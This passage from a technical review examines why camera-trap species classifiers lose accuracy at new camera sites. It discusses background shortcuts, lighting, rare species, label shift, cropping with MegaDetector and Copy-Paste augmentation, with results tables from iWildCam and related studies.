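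An experiment on WILDS supports this. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any training camera, which scrambles habitat as well as detail, gave a macro F1 at new cameras 1.8 points lower than using only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the species. A similar comparison on bird recordings, where background noise indicates the region, found a 4.1-point difference. But on WILDS, even using backgrounds from any training camera beat standard training by 4.5 points. Removing the misleading details therefore helped more than losing the habitat cue hurt, which makes removing backgrounds look less harmful than Theorem 4 suggests.

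The simulations also qualify the theorem. With only 5,000 training examples in total, ignoring all camera-dependent features worked better than standard training when there were few cameras and worse when there were many. Discarding the background might therefore help a project with a handful of cameras but not one with hundreds.

Research on recognising individual animals faces the same trade-off. *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling* (2024) argues that the background can give probabilistic evidence about an animal's identity, through the place or the time of day, but tends to change more than the animal does between training and use. The paper therefore models the animal and the background separately.

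A classifier that relies on habitat will be worse at recognising animals in unexpected places, yet a sighting at the edge of a species' expanding range may be the record an ecologist most wants. An average score does not show this weakness. Gao and colleagues reply, correctly, that swaps as drastic as moving animals from Kenya to Guatemala are unlikely in practice, but this is less obviously true of moves between a forest and the farmland next to it. The benefit of the habitat cue probably also depends on how widely the cameras are spread. In the WILDS data, habitat partly indicates the country, which it could not do among the Caltech locations.

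### Light, distance and camera angle

Scenery is only part of what changes at a new camera. Beery and colleagues list six factors that make camera-trap photos difficult. The last column below gives inferred reasons why each factor could vary by site.

| Factor | Effect on the photo | Why it could differ between cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Illumination | The animal does not stand out | Shade, direction of the sun, type of flash |
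| Motion blur | Outline and markings smear, especially at night | Flash power and exposure settings |
| Small size in the frame | Few pixels show the animal | Distance from the camera to the trail |
| Occlusion | Bushes or rocks hide part of the body | Plants in front of the lens |
| Camouflage | The animal blends into the scene | Colour of the local ground and vegetation |
| Perspective | A close animal shows only part of its body | Height and angle of the camera |

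In the four-feature model, blur that was equally common at every camera would act as noise, lowering the ID and OOD scores together without producing a gap. A factor can cause a gap if it differs between cameras, or if it hides the animal so that the classifier has to rely on the background. In the second case, poor image quality and the background shortcut would reinforce each other. The 2018 study did not test for that interaction, but it follows from how the shortcut works.

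The type of flash differs between cameras. Of the three Caltech locations whose photos the paper shows side by side, two had infrared cameras and one had a white flash. If a species' night photos all come from infrared cameras, the classifier can learn to recognise it as a pale grey shape and may then fail to recognise it in colour at the next site. Flash type would then be a spurious feature like tilt, except that it changes the animal's own pixels. Cropping a photo to the animal doesn't remove this effect, so lighting is a plausible contributor to the gap that remained after the Caltech team cropped the animals.

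That team flipped photos, cropped them at random and distorted their colours during training, but the gap still appeared. Moderate colour changes were not enough to prevent it, though they poorly imitate the difference between infrared and white flash.

*Towards Automatic Wild Animal Monitoring* (2016) attributes blur and overexposure to the camera hardware and to settings such as flash power and the time between frames. *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023) warns that animals active only at night may appear only in dark, blurred and noisy photos, and that a classifier can learn an artefact, such as the streak left by a flying bat, instead of the animal. The paper does not measure this effect.

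Misclassified photos give some support to the list. Miao and colleagues looked at reedbuck photos that their classifier had labelled as other antelopes, and found distant animals, overexposed photos and bodies cut off by the frame. Some photos contained several species. In one labelled "reedbuck", the reedbuck were tiny specks behind an impala, and the classifier had predicted "impala". Some apparent recognition errors are therefore problems with the labels.

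The best numerical evidence on image quality comes from the Caltech detectors. Their drop in performance at new locations nearly disappeared when they could use the most confident frame of a burst. Beery and colleagues conclude that the models handled the six factors better at locations they had seen, and that a burst usually includes at least one easier frame. The detectors' failures include examples of all six factors. The failures that remained with bursts were those where every frame was difficult or the burst had only one frame. These results are for detecting animals, and identifying species depends on finer detail, which blur and darkness destroy sooner.

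A 2026 study by Jeon and colleagues suggests that cameras differ in difficulty even for a model that was not trained on labels from any of them. They tested BioCLIP 2, a large model pretrained on images of living things, at 546 cameras and gave it the list of species to expect at each. Its accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others. They had already removed photos in which MegaDetector had not detected an animal with high confidence, so the photos where animals were hardest to find do not explain the spread. It could come from light, angle or distance, or from which species live at each site, since two similar deer species are harder to tell apart than a deer and a bear.

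The 2018 paper doesn't report separate errors for day and night photos, or for infrared and white flash, so readers can't tell how much of its performance gap comes from backgrounds and how much from lighting. Researchers could begin to separate the two using WILDS without any new labels, because every photo has a date and time. They would need to compare day and night scores at both old and new cameras, since a low night score at new cameras could just mean that night photos are hard everywhere.

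### How much of the drop each cause explains

The Caltech study's cropping test is one of the two experiments that come closest to measuring the effect of backgrounds. Cropping roughly halved the gap in error between familiar and new locations, but that reduction can't simply be attributed to removing the background, because a crop also enlarges the animal and shows the classifier where it is. Cropping also reduced the error at familiar locations by 10.9 points, even though the backgrounds there were not new. Some of the benefit at new locations must therefore come from a larger, clearer animal, but how much is unknown. Crops also retain some background around the legs and between the horns, so backgrounds may explain part of the remaining gap too.

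Swapping backgrounds changes the scenery without enlarging the animal. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it raised macro F1 by 6.3 points at new cameras and 3.7 at old ones, narrowing the gap between them from 16.3 to 13.7 points. This 2.6-point reduction, about a sixth of the gap, is more likely to underestimate the effect of spurious scenery than to overestimate it. The replacement backgrounds come from the same 243 cameras, so a classifier can still learn their details, and a pasted animal may have an edge that no real photo has. The animal also keeps the light, blur and angle of its original photo, so any loss due to those would remain in the 13.7 points, along with losses on species that have too few training photos.

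## Rare species and changing species mixes as causes of failure

Most species in iWildCam have few photos, and pasting an animal onto new backgrounds adds no new photos of the animal itself. The proportions of species also differ from camera to camera. Both problems can lower a classifier's scores at a new camera even when it ignores the background.

### Few photos from few cameras

In the WILDS data, the ten largest classes contain about 69% of the photos. The other 172 classes share the remaining 31%, an average of roughly 370 photos each, or 0.18% of the dataset. At most 31 of these classes could reach 1%, so most species are far below it.

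The photos of a rare species also come from few cameras. Irie and colleagues' counts imply that the average class appears at fewer than 19 of the 323 cameras. "Empty" and the common animals probably appear at many more, so a rare species may well appear at only two or three.

Having few photos of a species is a bigger problem when they also come from few cameras. Sixty photos of a species might be twelve bursts of five, all from two cameras. The classifier then has only twelve encounters to learn from, and the two backgrounds predict the species in the training data as well as its markings do.

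An experiment on the Caltech photos shows how much such a class can lose. Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, used the CCT-20 training set, in which only 44 of 13,553 photos show deer. Deer are common at other Caltech cameras, so the team could add test photos from 65 new locations, about 6,000 of them of deer. They trained a classifier on cropped animals, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet without its animal classes, so that it had never seen a deer. Its error rates were:

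| Class | Error at seen cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 29.3% | 77.7% |
| All other classes | 10.2% | 31.1% |

The error on deer rose by 48 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other classes. The 29.3% error on deer at known cameras is probably too low for a rare species, because almost every deer photo in that test set closely resembles a training photo.

### When the species mix changes

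Deer were rare only at the cameras that happened to supply the training photos. Such a change in how often each species appears between training and test cameras is called *label shift*. Bayes' rule explains why it causes errors:

P(species | photo) ∝ P(photo | species) · P(species)

The first factor on the right measures how well the photo fits the species, and the second measures how common the species is. A classifier trained with ERM learns the product of the two, so its probabilities depend partly on the species mix in the training photos.

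Suppose a blurred photo fits an ocelot three times as well as an agouti, a large rodent, and no other species is possible. If 10% of the training animals were ocelots, the classifier weighs the two like this:

ocelot : agouti = 3 · 0.10 : 1 · 0.90 = 0.30 : 0.90, so ocelot gets 25%

At a camera where half of the animals are ocelots, the right calculation is:

ocelot : agouti = 3 · 0.50 : 1 · 0.50 = 1.50 : 0.50, so ocelot gets 75%

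The classifier labels the photo "agouti" at both cameras, but at the second it should have chosen "ocelot". A clear photo that fits an ocelot 100 times as well as an agouti would have a 92% probability of being an ocelot under the training mix and 99% under the new one, so the classifier would label it correctly either way. Label shift therefore causes the most errors on blurred, dark and distant photos.

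Suppose that 60% of ocelot photos and 20% of agouti photos are blurred in this way, and that the classifier gets every clear photo right. Among 100 animals in the training mix, it mislabels 6 ocelots, for an accuracy of 94%. Among 100 animals at the new camera, it mislabels 30 ocelots, and its accuracy falls to 70%. It correctly identifies 40% of the ocelots in both cases, but its precision on agoutis drops from 94% to 63%.

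Recall, the share of a species that the classifier recognises, gives a rough test for label shift. If only the species mix changes, and each species looks the same at every camera, the recall of each species stays constant. In the Caltech experiment, recall for deer fell from 71% to 22%, so a change in the mix cannot be the whole explanation. The deer at the new cameras must also have looked different to the classifier, whether because of their pose, the light or the background.

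Label shift and the background shortcut are hard to separate in practice. Beery and colleagues observed in the 2018 contest data that each camera had its own mix of classes. A network that recognises a camera's scene can use that mix to improve its answers on blurred photos, but it cannot do this at a camera it has not seen before. Some of the ID score therefore probably reflects knowledge of what usually appears at each camera.

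### How a few photos can move macro F1

Macro F1 weights all classes equally, so in a test set with 100 classes, each class is worth one point on a 100-point scale. If a species appears only in a single burst of two photos, a classifier will often get both right or both wrong, which moves the score by up to a full point. Three such species could produce a three-point difference, which is about the gap needed for a significant result when comparing two methods with three runs each.

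A rare species' score also falls when a classifier mistakes common species for it. Suppose a species has 5 photos among the 42,791 in the OOD test set, and a classifier finds all 5. If it also gives that species' label to 0.1% of the other photos, it makes 43 false identifications. The F1 for the species is then 2·5 / (2·5 + 43), or 19%. A more cautious classifier that finds 4 of the 5 and makes 10 false identifications scores 42%. A training method that makes a classifier predict rare species more often can therefore raise their recall and still lower macro F1.

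### Giving rare species more weight in training

The simplest remedy for imbalance is to multiply the loss on each photo by a weight that is larger for rarer classes. Koh and colleagues weighted the classes so that each had the same total influence on training. The results were worse than ERM's on every measure:

| Training | Macro F1, seen cameras | Macro F1, new cameras | Accuracy, seen cameras | Accuracy, new cameras |
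|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0 | 31.0 | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Equal label weights | 42.2 | 26.2 | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Macro F1 fell by 4.8 points at both seen and new cameras, so the gap between them stayed at 16.0 points. The drop is much larger than the variation between runs. Balancing the classes also lowered Wu and colleagues' whole-photo score in the 2019 contest.

One likely reason is the size of the weights. The training set has about 44,000 empty photos, so each photo in a class of 10 needs about 4,400 times as much weight for the class to match the empty photos' total. If those 10 photos are two bursts from one camera, the network spends much of its training memorising two encounters and their background. Any mislabelled photo among them gets the same weight. Koh's team generally reused the settings they had chosen for ERM, so a milder or better-tuned weighting might have done less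 damage.

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attentional Biased Stochastic Gradient for Imbalanced Classification*, proposed a method, ABSGD, that weights individual photos instead of classes. At each training step, the weight of photo i is

wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / λ) / s

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the photo, s is a running average of exp(ℓ/λ) over recent photos, and λ controls how strongly the weights differ. With the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and with λ = 1, the weight is proportional to 1/p. A photo with p = 0.1 then gets nine times the weight of one with p = 0.9. With λ = 5 the ratio is only about 1.6, and as λ grows the method approaches ERM.

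Rare species tend to gain weight under ABSGD because the network fits them less well, but an easy photo of a rare species gains little, which is an advantage over equal label weights. The drawback for camera traps is that wrong labels also cause high losses. An empty last frame labelled "ocelot" because of the rest of its burst would get a large weight once the network has learned to recognise empty scenes. Qi and colleagues note that extreme settings, in which only the photo with the highest loss counts, are sensitive to such outliers. They train the network normally at first and apply ABSGD afterwards, so that the rare photos have less influence on the features it learns.

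Another approach, *logit adjustment*, corrects for the training mix by dividing each probability by the species' share of the training photos and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the example, the classifier's 25% for ocelot and 75% for agouti become 0.25/0.10 and 0.75/0.90, which rescale to 75% and 25%. These are the right probabilities for a camera where half the animals are ocelots. At a camera with the training mix, the original probabilities were right, and the adjustment introduces an error as large as the one it corrects at the other camera. With 182 classes, the adjustment treats all of them as equally likely, which doesn't match real cameras, since most have only a handful. To work properly, the correction needs an estimate of the mix at the new camera.

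### Balanced losses on photos from other projects

A larger recent test of such losses is Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*. NACTI is a collection of 3.7 million North American camera-trap photos in 48 animal classes, and more than half of the photos show domestic cows. They limited each class to 100,000 photos, which left 816,495, cropped each photo to MegaDetector's most confident box and trained a ResNet-50 with four losses:

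- Cross-entropy is the standard loss, −ln p.
- Focal loss multiplies it by (1 − p)^γ. With γ = 2, a photo with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%.
- Weighted cross-entropy gives rarer classes larger weights.
- LDAM subtracts a margin from the score of the correct class during training. The margin is larger for rarer classes, so the network has to separate them more clearly from the others.

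They tested on a random 10% of the NACTI photos and on photos from three other projects. The figures below are accuracies for training with a schedule that lowers the learning rate when progress stalls:

| Loss | NACTI, random split | ENA | Caltech | Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.34% | 48.27% | 62.09% | 31.91% |
| Focal | 99.31% | 49.78% | 62.99% | 22.45% |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 99.35% | 51.20% | 63.66% | 32.71% |
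| LDAM | 99.40% | 52.55% | 63.75% | 35.71% |

The random split can put photos from one burst in both the training and test sets, so its 99% score is weak evidence of performance on new cameras. On the other projects' photos, LDAM beat cross-entropy by 1.7 to 4.3 points, though the comparison doesn't measure variation between training runs. The learning-rate schedule mattered more, raising the accuracy of plain cross-entropy by 10.0 points on ENA and 9.2 on Caltech but lowering it by 1.6 on Missouri.

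An average score can hide complete failure on individual species. Even with LDAM, the classifier recognised none of the 427 wild turkeys or 63 horses in ENA, and these two classes caused about 30% of its errors there. It labelled 44% of the horses as cows and 30% as red deer, both common in the training data. The turkey errors were a little less serious, because it labelled 45% of the turkeys "unidentified bird", which is vague but not false.

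Rarity cannot explain all of these failures. Wild boar is one of the most common classes in NACTI, yet LDAM recognised at most 0.05% of the wild boar in the Missouri photos and usually labelled them "red deer". Liu and Burghardt blame the losses designed for rare species, arguing that these give common species margins that are too small when conditions change. They note that the schedule lowered LDAM's Missouri accuracy from 38.95% to 35.71%. But plain cross-entropy, which has no such margins, also lost accuracy with the schedule, and was less accurate than LDAM with or without it. Liu and Burghardt's broader conclusion, that adjusting the loss cannot make up for views of an animal missing from the training data, has better support.

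Imbalance also causes trouble when a project updates a model at a single camera. In the streaming tests by Jeon and colleagues, BioCLIP 2 averaged 75.8% balanced accuracy over 20 cameras without updates. After ordinary training on each camera's labelled past photos, its average on later photos fell to 53.2%. The team attributes the drop to the few, very unevenly distributed photos from each period and to changes in species and backgrounds between periods. Combining a loss designed for imbalance with a method that updates only a small part of the network raised the average to 82.2%, but the figures do not show how much each technique contributed. The main evaluation also excludes species with fewer than ten photos in a period, so the results show little about the rarest animals.

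### Simulated deer

If the problem is missing views of an animal, more varied photos should help more than larger weights. Beery and colleagues tested this by adding computer-generated deer to the 44 real ones. They rendered the generated deer in two simulated woodlands, varying the animal model, pose and light, and placed a virtual flash on the camera for night scenes.

At new cameras, adding 120 simulated photos of deer to the training data reduced the error on deer by 28%, and adding 100,000 reduced it by 39%, while the error on other species rose by less than 0.5%. Adding 1.4 million reduced the error on deer by 88% but raised the error on other species by 13%, because the classifier labeled too many animals "deer". Repeating the 44 real photos of deer to match the number of simulated ones gave worse results than adding no photos. The benefit therefore came from new views of deer, not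 from the larger share of deer in training.

Adding simulated deer photos set only in the day or only at night cut the error on deer at new cameras by about 20%, while an even mixture cut it by about 40%. About half of the real deer photos were taken at night. Simulated photos of coyotes, a common species, were much less useful. These photos, rendered from wolf models, slightly improved coyote recognition at new cameras but made the results for deer worse.

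In a run with 100,000 simulated photos, the error on deer at seen cameras rose from 29.3% to 52.1%. Beery and colleagues explain that the original classifier could succeed there by memorising near-identical photos, and that the simulated deer forced it to learn a more general representation of the animal. Two later studies on the same deer found gains at seen cameras as well, using a different network pretrained on all of ImageNet, so the gain at new cameras is the more consistent result.

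The network still grouped the simulated deer almost entirely apart from real ones. In *Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes*, Lanzini and Beery (2021) used a second network to give 10,000 simulated photos the colours of real camera-trap photos. Compared with training on real photos only, adding the original simulated deer reduced the error on deer by 36% at new cameras and 16% at seen ones. Adding the recoloured deer reduced it by 48% and 37%. The recolouring barely changed the texture of the fur, so most of the extra gain probably came from colour and brightness.

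Das, Bruintjes and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adaptation for Rare Classes Augmented with Synthetic Samples*, changed the training instead of the photos. Their DeerDANN adds a small network that learns to distinguish simulated from real deer, and penalises the classifier for any features that make this possible. DeerCORAL makes the statistics of the classifier's outputs match between a set with simulated deer and one with real deer. The table gives accuracies on cropped animals:

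| Model and simulated deer | Deer, seen cameras | Deer, new cameras | Other species, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, none | 51.7% | 31.1% | 75.1% |
| Inception-v3, 10,000 | 68.3% | 67.4% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-50, 10,000 | 58.7% | 42.3% | 74.1% |
| DeerDANN, 8,000 | 96.4% | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| DeerCORAL, 2,000 | 97.1% | 82.5% | 74.7% |

Both methods build on ResNet-50 and outperform the plain version by about 40 points at new cameras, with almost no loss on the other species. The scores may be somewhat optimistic, because the team apparently chose the number of simulated deer for each method based on its results at new cameras.

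These experiments show that having only 44 photos of a species does not always make a classifier fail on it at new cameras. But they cover only deer, which were common in the test photos, so false identifications had little effect on the results. At cameras where deer are rare, a few coyotes mislabeled as deer could outnumber the correctly labeled deer. Each new species also requires a 3D model and, with the 2019 tools, the help of a graphics artist.

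### Species with no training photos

Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier with 100,000 simulated deer in place of the 44 real ones. It recognised 31% of the deer at new cameras but only 6% at cameras used in training. At new cameras, the classifier trained on the 44 real deer alone recognised 22%, and one trained on both real and simulated deer recognised 56%. Simulation could therefore give a project a weak initial classifier for an animal that none of its cameras has photographed.

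WILDS has no such species in its test sets, so its scores don't measure this ability, whereas the 2019 contest included five.

BioCLIP 2 compares a photo with the names of candidate species and chooses the closest match, so it can name an animal without any labelled camera-trap photos of it. Jeon and colleagues gave it a list of the species expected at each camera. This list is also a crude correction for label shift, since it sets the probability of every species not on it to zero and requires no photos from the site. The correction fails for unexpected animals, because the model always gives them the name of a species on the list.

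## Cropping animals and swapping backgrounds

A project can reduce a classifier's reliance on the background without collecting new photos. It can crop each photo to the animal before classifying it, or paste animals into other scenes during training so that no single scene predicts the species. Both approaches need a program that finds the animal, usually MegaDetector in camera-trap work.

### A general detector and a local classifier

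MegaDetector draws boxes around animals without naming them. In their 2019 paper on image-review pipelines, Beery and colleagues proposed using it as the first of two stages:

1. The detector runs on all of a project's photos, and the software sets aside those without a confident detection as empty.
2. The software crops the remaining photos to the boxes.
3. The project trains its own species classifier on the crops, using the labels it already has for the whole photos.
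4. For new photos, the detector makes the crops, the classifier names the animals, and people review the results, for example by starting with the least confident ones.

The team ran the detector on 4.8 million photos from the Idaho Department of Fish and Game. Sixteen single-GPU machines processed them in under three days. The project owner estimated that setting aside photos without a confident detection spared people from reviewing about 80% of the collection. Average precision ranged from 0.885 to 0.988 across regions, although the detector's training set had no camera-trap photos with snow. The detector mistook some branches and rocks for animals, and the team reduced these errors by discarding boxes that stayed in the same position for many frames. The Idaho species classifier was still in training when the paper appeared, so the case study is evidence for the detector but not yet for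 the whole pipeline.

A detector is likely to transfer better than a classifier for two reasons. It learns from boxes that show roughly which pixels belong to the animal, whereas a species label covers the whole photo, so a classifier can learn from the mud as readily as from the horns. It also has a single animal class, so photos of deer, boar and porcupines all help it learn to tell an animal from a bush, and a change in the species mix affects it less. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, but researchers still pair a detector with a classifier. Fergus, who calls finding animals the easier and more transferable problem, left MegaDetector v6 unchanged in his 2026 British system and retrained only the classifier, on 42,719 crops in 28 classes.

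The result of every cropping test also depends on which photos trained the detector. If some came from the test cameras, the detector will probably draw better boxes at those cameras than at a camera that neither it nor the classifier was trained on.

### Whole photos and crops at new cameras

Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, trained three networks on the Caltech photos in three ways: on whole photos, on MegaDetector crops, and on crops from which Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, had removed the background. The table gives accuracy at old cameras, then at new ones:

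| Network | Whole photo | Crop | Crop without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 84.4% → 54.4% | 89.6% → 75.2% | 87.3% → 70.8% |
| BEiTV2 | 85.9% → 53.0% | 90.1% → 75.0% | 89.2% → 75.5% |
| EfficientViT-L3 | 83.5% → 60.4% | 87.2% → 76.9% | 85.5% → 74.2% |

On average, cropping raised accuracy by about 4 points at old cameras and 20 at new ones, which narrowed the gap from 29 points to 13. Removing the rest of the background (third column) did not narrow it further, which suggests that the scenery left inside the box did not cause the remaining gap. However, Segment Anything was less reliable on infrared photos and small animals, so bad masks may have hidden a benefit.

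The gain at new cameras is uncertain because these scores come from the Caltech validation photos, where all of the "new" photos came from a single camera. On larger collections, cropping raised accuracy by 10 points for New Zealand photos and 5.2 points for Central European ones. Vyskočil and Picek suggest that the European gain was smaller because MegaDetector had probably not been trained on those photos. If so, 5 points may be the better estimate for a project with its own unpublished data.

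A study in Borneo held out far more cameras. In *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (2022), Norman, Bischoff and colleagues sorted camera sites into five levels of disturbance, from untouched forest to open ground, and withheld 10% of the cameras at each level. They trained Inception-v3 on 14 classes. With all five levels in the training set, the mean F1 at new cameras was 0.47 for whole photos and 0.77 for crops. When they left one level out of training and tested on it, the scores were 0.41 and 0.73.

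Cropping also appears to have narrowed the gap between old and new cameras in Borneo. A classifier trained on whole photos from four disturbance levels averaged 0.74 at old cameras and 0.44 at new cameras in the same levels. A classifier trained on cropped photos from all five levels scored 0.87 and 0.77. The gaps, 0.30 and 0.10, are not strictly comparable because the classifiers were trained on different numbers of levels and the team used different rules to choose the classes for the old-camera and new-camera tests.

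Classifiers still depended somewhat on habitat after cropping. Those trained on cropped photos from one disturbance level scored 0.62 on the other levels, while those trained on four levels scored 0.73, even though Norman's team kept the number of training photos the same. The extra levels may have helped by adding more varied scenery around the animal, or just more cameras with different light and angles.

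Cropping also enlarges the animal, so it is hard to measure the benefit of removing the background separately. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) partly separates the two effects by comparing crops with full frames at 224 and 896 pixels. Quadrupling the width modestly improved two of the three networks, but crops still did better for all three. Resolution alone therefore does not seem to explain the benefit, at least for detecting disease in one species.

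Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) found in *To crop or not to crop* that adding a detection stage improved macro F1 by around 25% on a very large dataset with many rare classes, and they reproduced the improvement on two public datasets. This is the broadest evidence for cropping, but the gain is an overall one and does not show how much cropping reduced the performance drop at new cameras.

### Where cropping fails

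If the detector misses an animal, a classifier that accepts only crops cannot identify it. Norman and colleagues left such photos out of their main comparison. When they added the photos back to the test set, accuracy fell by 5% for the cropped classifier and by 1% for the whole-photo one. Most of the missed animals were entering or leaving the frame, with only a leg or tail in view. People had probably labelled some of them using other photos from the same ten-photo burst.

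A pipeline can send photos without a detection to a second classifier that works on whole photos. Vyskočil and Picek found that this gave accuracies of 67.2% to 68.2%, depending on the network, compared with 49.1% to 50.1% when they labeled those photos empty. Using one classifier for both crops and whole photos was simpler but about one point less accurate. In the Borneo results, networks trained on crops did much worse when tested on whole photos, so the training photos should match the photos the classifier will receive. *Bag of Tricks for Long-Tail Visual Recognition of Animal Species* (2022) describes a similar safeguard, which uses the whole photo whenever the detector's best box has a confidence of 0.6 or less.

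Cropping also discards most of the habitat, which can help identify a blurred animal. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025), a guide to building a pipeline for research groups, says the context in whole photos may sometimes help, but still favours crops overall. The leading iWildCam entries combined a network for crops with one for whole photos, as did Cunha and colleagues in their 2026 system. This suggests that habitat is somewhat useful, though the 2021 winners valued the whole-photo network mainly for herds.

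The choice of detector version is also unsettled. Fergus used MegaDetector v6, which Microsoft designed with an emphasis on efficiency. Cunha's team used another recent release, v1000 Redwood. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) also used v1000 Redwood, for its reported accuracy gain over the older v5a, and reports that the v6 release available at the time did worse on an unpublished internal test. Measuring how much the version matters for species identification would require training the same classifier on boxes from each version and testing it at held-out cameras. Cunha's competition results come close to such a test, but they measure counting as well as classification.

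### The Copy-Paste algorithm

A cropping pipeline needs a detector every time it runs, so it can fail at a new camera if the detector misses an animal. Copy-Paste, which Gao and colleagues tested on WILDS in 2023, changes only the training photos. The trained classifier takes whole photos and doesn't need a detector.

Each training photo x has a species label y and a mask m, which is 1 for pixels inside the animal's outline and 0 elsewhere. Gao's team used the masks that the iWildCam organisers had released. MegaDetector had drawn the boxes, and a second model, DeepMAC, had traced the animal inside each box. For a photo of an ocelot, the algorithm works like this:

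1. List the empty training photos that may serve as backgrounds. The training set has 48,021 empty photos among its 129,809.
2. If the list has no entries, or if the photo itself is empty, leave the photo unchanged.
3. Otherwise copy out the pixels inside the mask.
4. Choose a photo b from the list at random and paste the ocelot onto it.
5. Train on the result with the label "ocelot".

In symbols, the new photo is

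x̃ = m · x + (1 − m) · b

where the multiplication applies pixel by pixel. The program alters only a share of the photos, and Gao's team tuned the probability of altering each one between 0.5 and 0.9. The classifier therefore still sees some ocelots where they really stood.

Gao and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the new background, which determines how much of the habitat is preserved. *All Backgrounds* allows any empty training photo, so an ocelot may be pasted onto a Kenyan savanna. *Same Y* allows only empty photos from cameras that recorded the species in the training set, which keeps the ocelot in places where ocelots occur without requiring any information about the site. *Same Country* allows only empty photos from cameras in the same country and was used to check whether Same Y preserves geography.

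Same Y is less useful for rare species. If only one camera recorded a species, the algorithm can paste the animal only onto that camera's own empty photos, so the link between species and scene remains. Having two or three cameras adds little variety. All Backgrounds would break the link, but it would also place the animal in habitats where it could not live.

### Scores on iWildCam

Gao's team compared Copy-Paste with eight other methods, using the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. Four of them alter the training photos without regard to cameras. RandAugment applies random distortions, such as rotations and colour changes. Cutout blanks out part of the photo. MixUp blends two photos and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photo into another and mixes the labels in proportion. The other four are meant to make the classifier ignore the camera. LISA applies MixUp or CutMix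 to photos of the same species from different cameras, while CDAN, DeepCORAL and IRM change the training objective instead of the photos.

The table gives mean macro F1 over five runs, with standard errors in brackets:

| Method | New cameras (OOD) | OOD change from no augmentation | Old cameras (ID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-Paste, Same Country | 36.7 (0.7) | +6.5 | 49.3 (0.9) |
| Copy-Paste, Same Y | 36.5 (0.4) | +6.3 | 50.2 (0.7) |
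| Copy-Paste, All Backgrounds | 34.7 (0.5) | +4.5 | 47.1 (1.1) |
| RandAugment | 33.3 (0.2) | +3.1 | 48.9 (0.2) |
| Cutout | 32.6 (0.4) | +2.4 | 47.9 (0.7) |
| DeepCORAL | 30.3 (0.6) | +0.1 | 42.4 (1.2) |
| No augmentation | 30.2 (0.3) | – | 46.5 (0.4) |
| LISA | 29.6 (0.4) | −0.6 | 45.4 (0.7) |
| MixUp | 28.9 (0.3) | −1.3 | 45.5 (0.6) |
| CDAN | 28.6 (0.2) | −1.6 | 41.2 (0.6) |
| CutMix | 28.4 (0.5) | −1.8 | 45.2 (0.7) |
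| IRM | 27.8 (0.1) | −2.4 | 39.4 (0.4) |

Same Y beat RandAugment, the best of the other methods, by 3.2 points at new cameras. The standard error of that difference is about 0.45, so random variation between training runs can't explain it. The tuning also looks fair, since each method had ten trial runs and the team chose the settings on the OOD validation cameras. But the comparison uses only one set of 48 test cameras.

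RandAugment and Cutout take little compute and don't need empty photos or, in Cutout's original form, bounding boxes. RandAugment alone achieved about half of Copy-Paste's gain, so a project without masks should probably start with it. However, it improved the score at old cameras almost as much as at new ones, so it barely narrowed the gap between them.

MixUp and CutMix worsened the results. Gao and colleagues suggest that such methods can damage the useful parts of a photo, the animal and its habitat, along with the misleading ones. The methods that train the network to ignore the camera lowered scores at old cameras by up to 7 points, and DeepCORAL's gain of 0.1 at new cameras is well within the noise.

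The Same Country result is hard to interpret because the organisers had released approximate coordinates for only about half of the locations. Gao's team pooled the rest into one group, "unknown country", so an animal in that group could still be pasted onto a background from the wrong continent. Same Country and Same Y may have nearly tied because the species records stand in for geography, or because a moderate number of misplaced animals did little harm.

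### Is the gain effective robustness?

Gao and colleagues report that Copy-Paste gives *effective robustness*, a higher score at new cameras than its score at old cameras would predict. They plotted their methods against the trend line that Miller and colleagues had fitted to ordinary models. Copy-Paste was above the line, while RandAugment and the other generic methods moved along it. The methods that ignore the camera were also above the line, although most of them scored below plain training at new cameras.

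A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Assume, as in the earlier example, a line with a slope of 1 on the probit scale, but this time passing through Gao's model without augmentation:

| Method | Expected OOD score | Actual OOD score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 32.3 | 33.3 | +1.0 |
| IRM | 24.2 | 27.8 | +3.6 |
| Copy-Paste, Same Y | 33.5 | 36.5 | +3.0 |

On this assumed line, IRM has more effective robustness than Copy-Paste, because its score at old cameras fell so far that the line predicts a very low score at new ones. An ecologist would still choose Copy-Paste, which leads by 8.7 points at new cameras and 10.8 at old ones. The exact effective robustness values depend on the slope, and ordinary models scatter enough around Miller's line that an offset of 3 points is only suggestive. Copy-Paste's raw scores, the best at both kinds of camera, are stronger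 evidence for it.

Copy-Paste (Same Y) helped less with a stronger starting model. The team also trained CLIP ViT-L/14, a large network pretrained on images paired with text, with and without Same Y. Macro F1 rose from 43.5 to 45.5 at new cameras and from 55.6 to 56.6 at old ones. The paper's text gives the gain as 1.1 points on iWildCam and 2 on a tumour dataset, but its results table reverses the two. The 2.0-point gain at new cameras is less than a third of the 6.3 points for the ResNet-50. Perhaps broader pretraining had already taught CLIP to rely less on local scenery, leaving Copy-Paste less to correct.

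### Masks, empty photos and later tests

Copy-Paste requires a reliable outline of each animal and empty photos from the project's own cameras. Empty photos are easy to get if the project keeps its false triggers, but some projects don't. For example, the Central European collection that Vyskočil and Picek used no longer had any empty photos when they trained on it.

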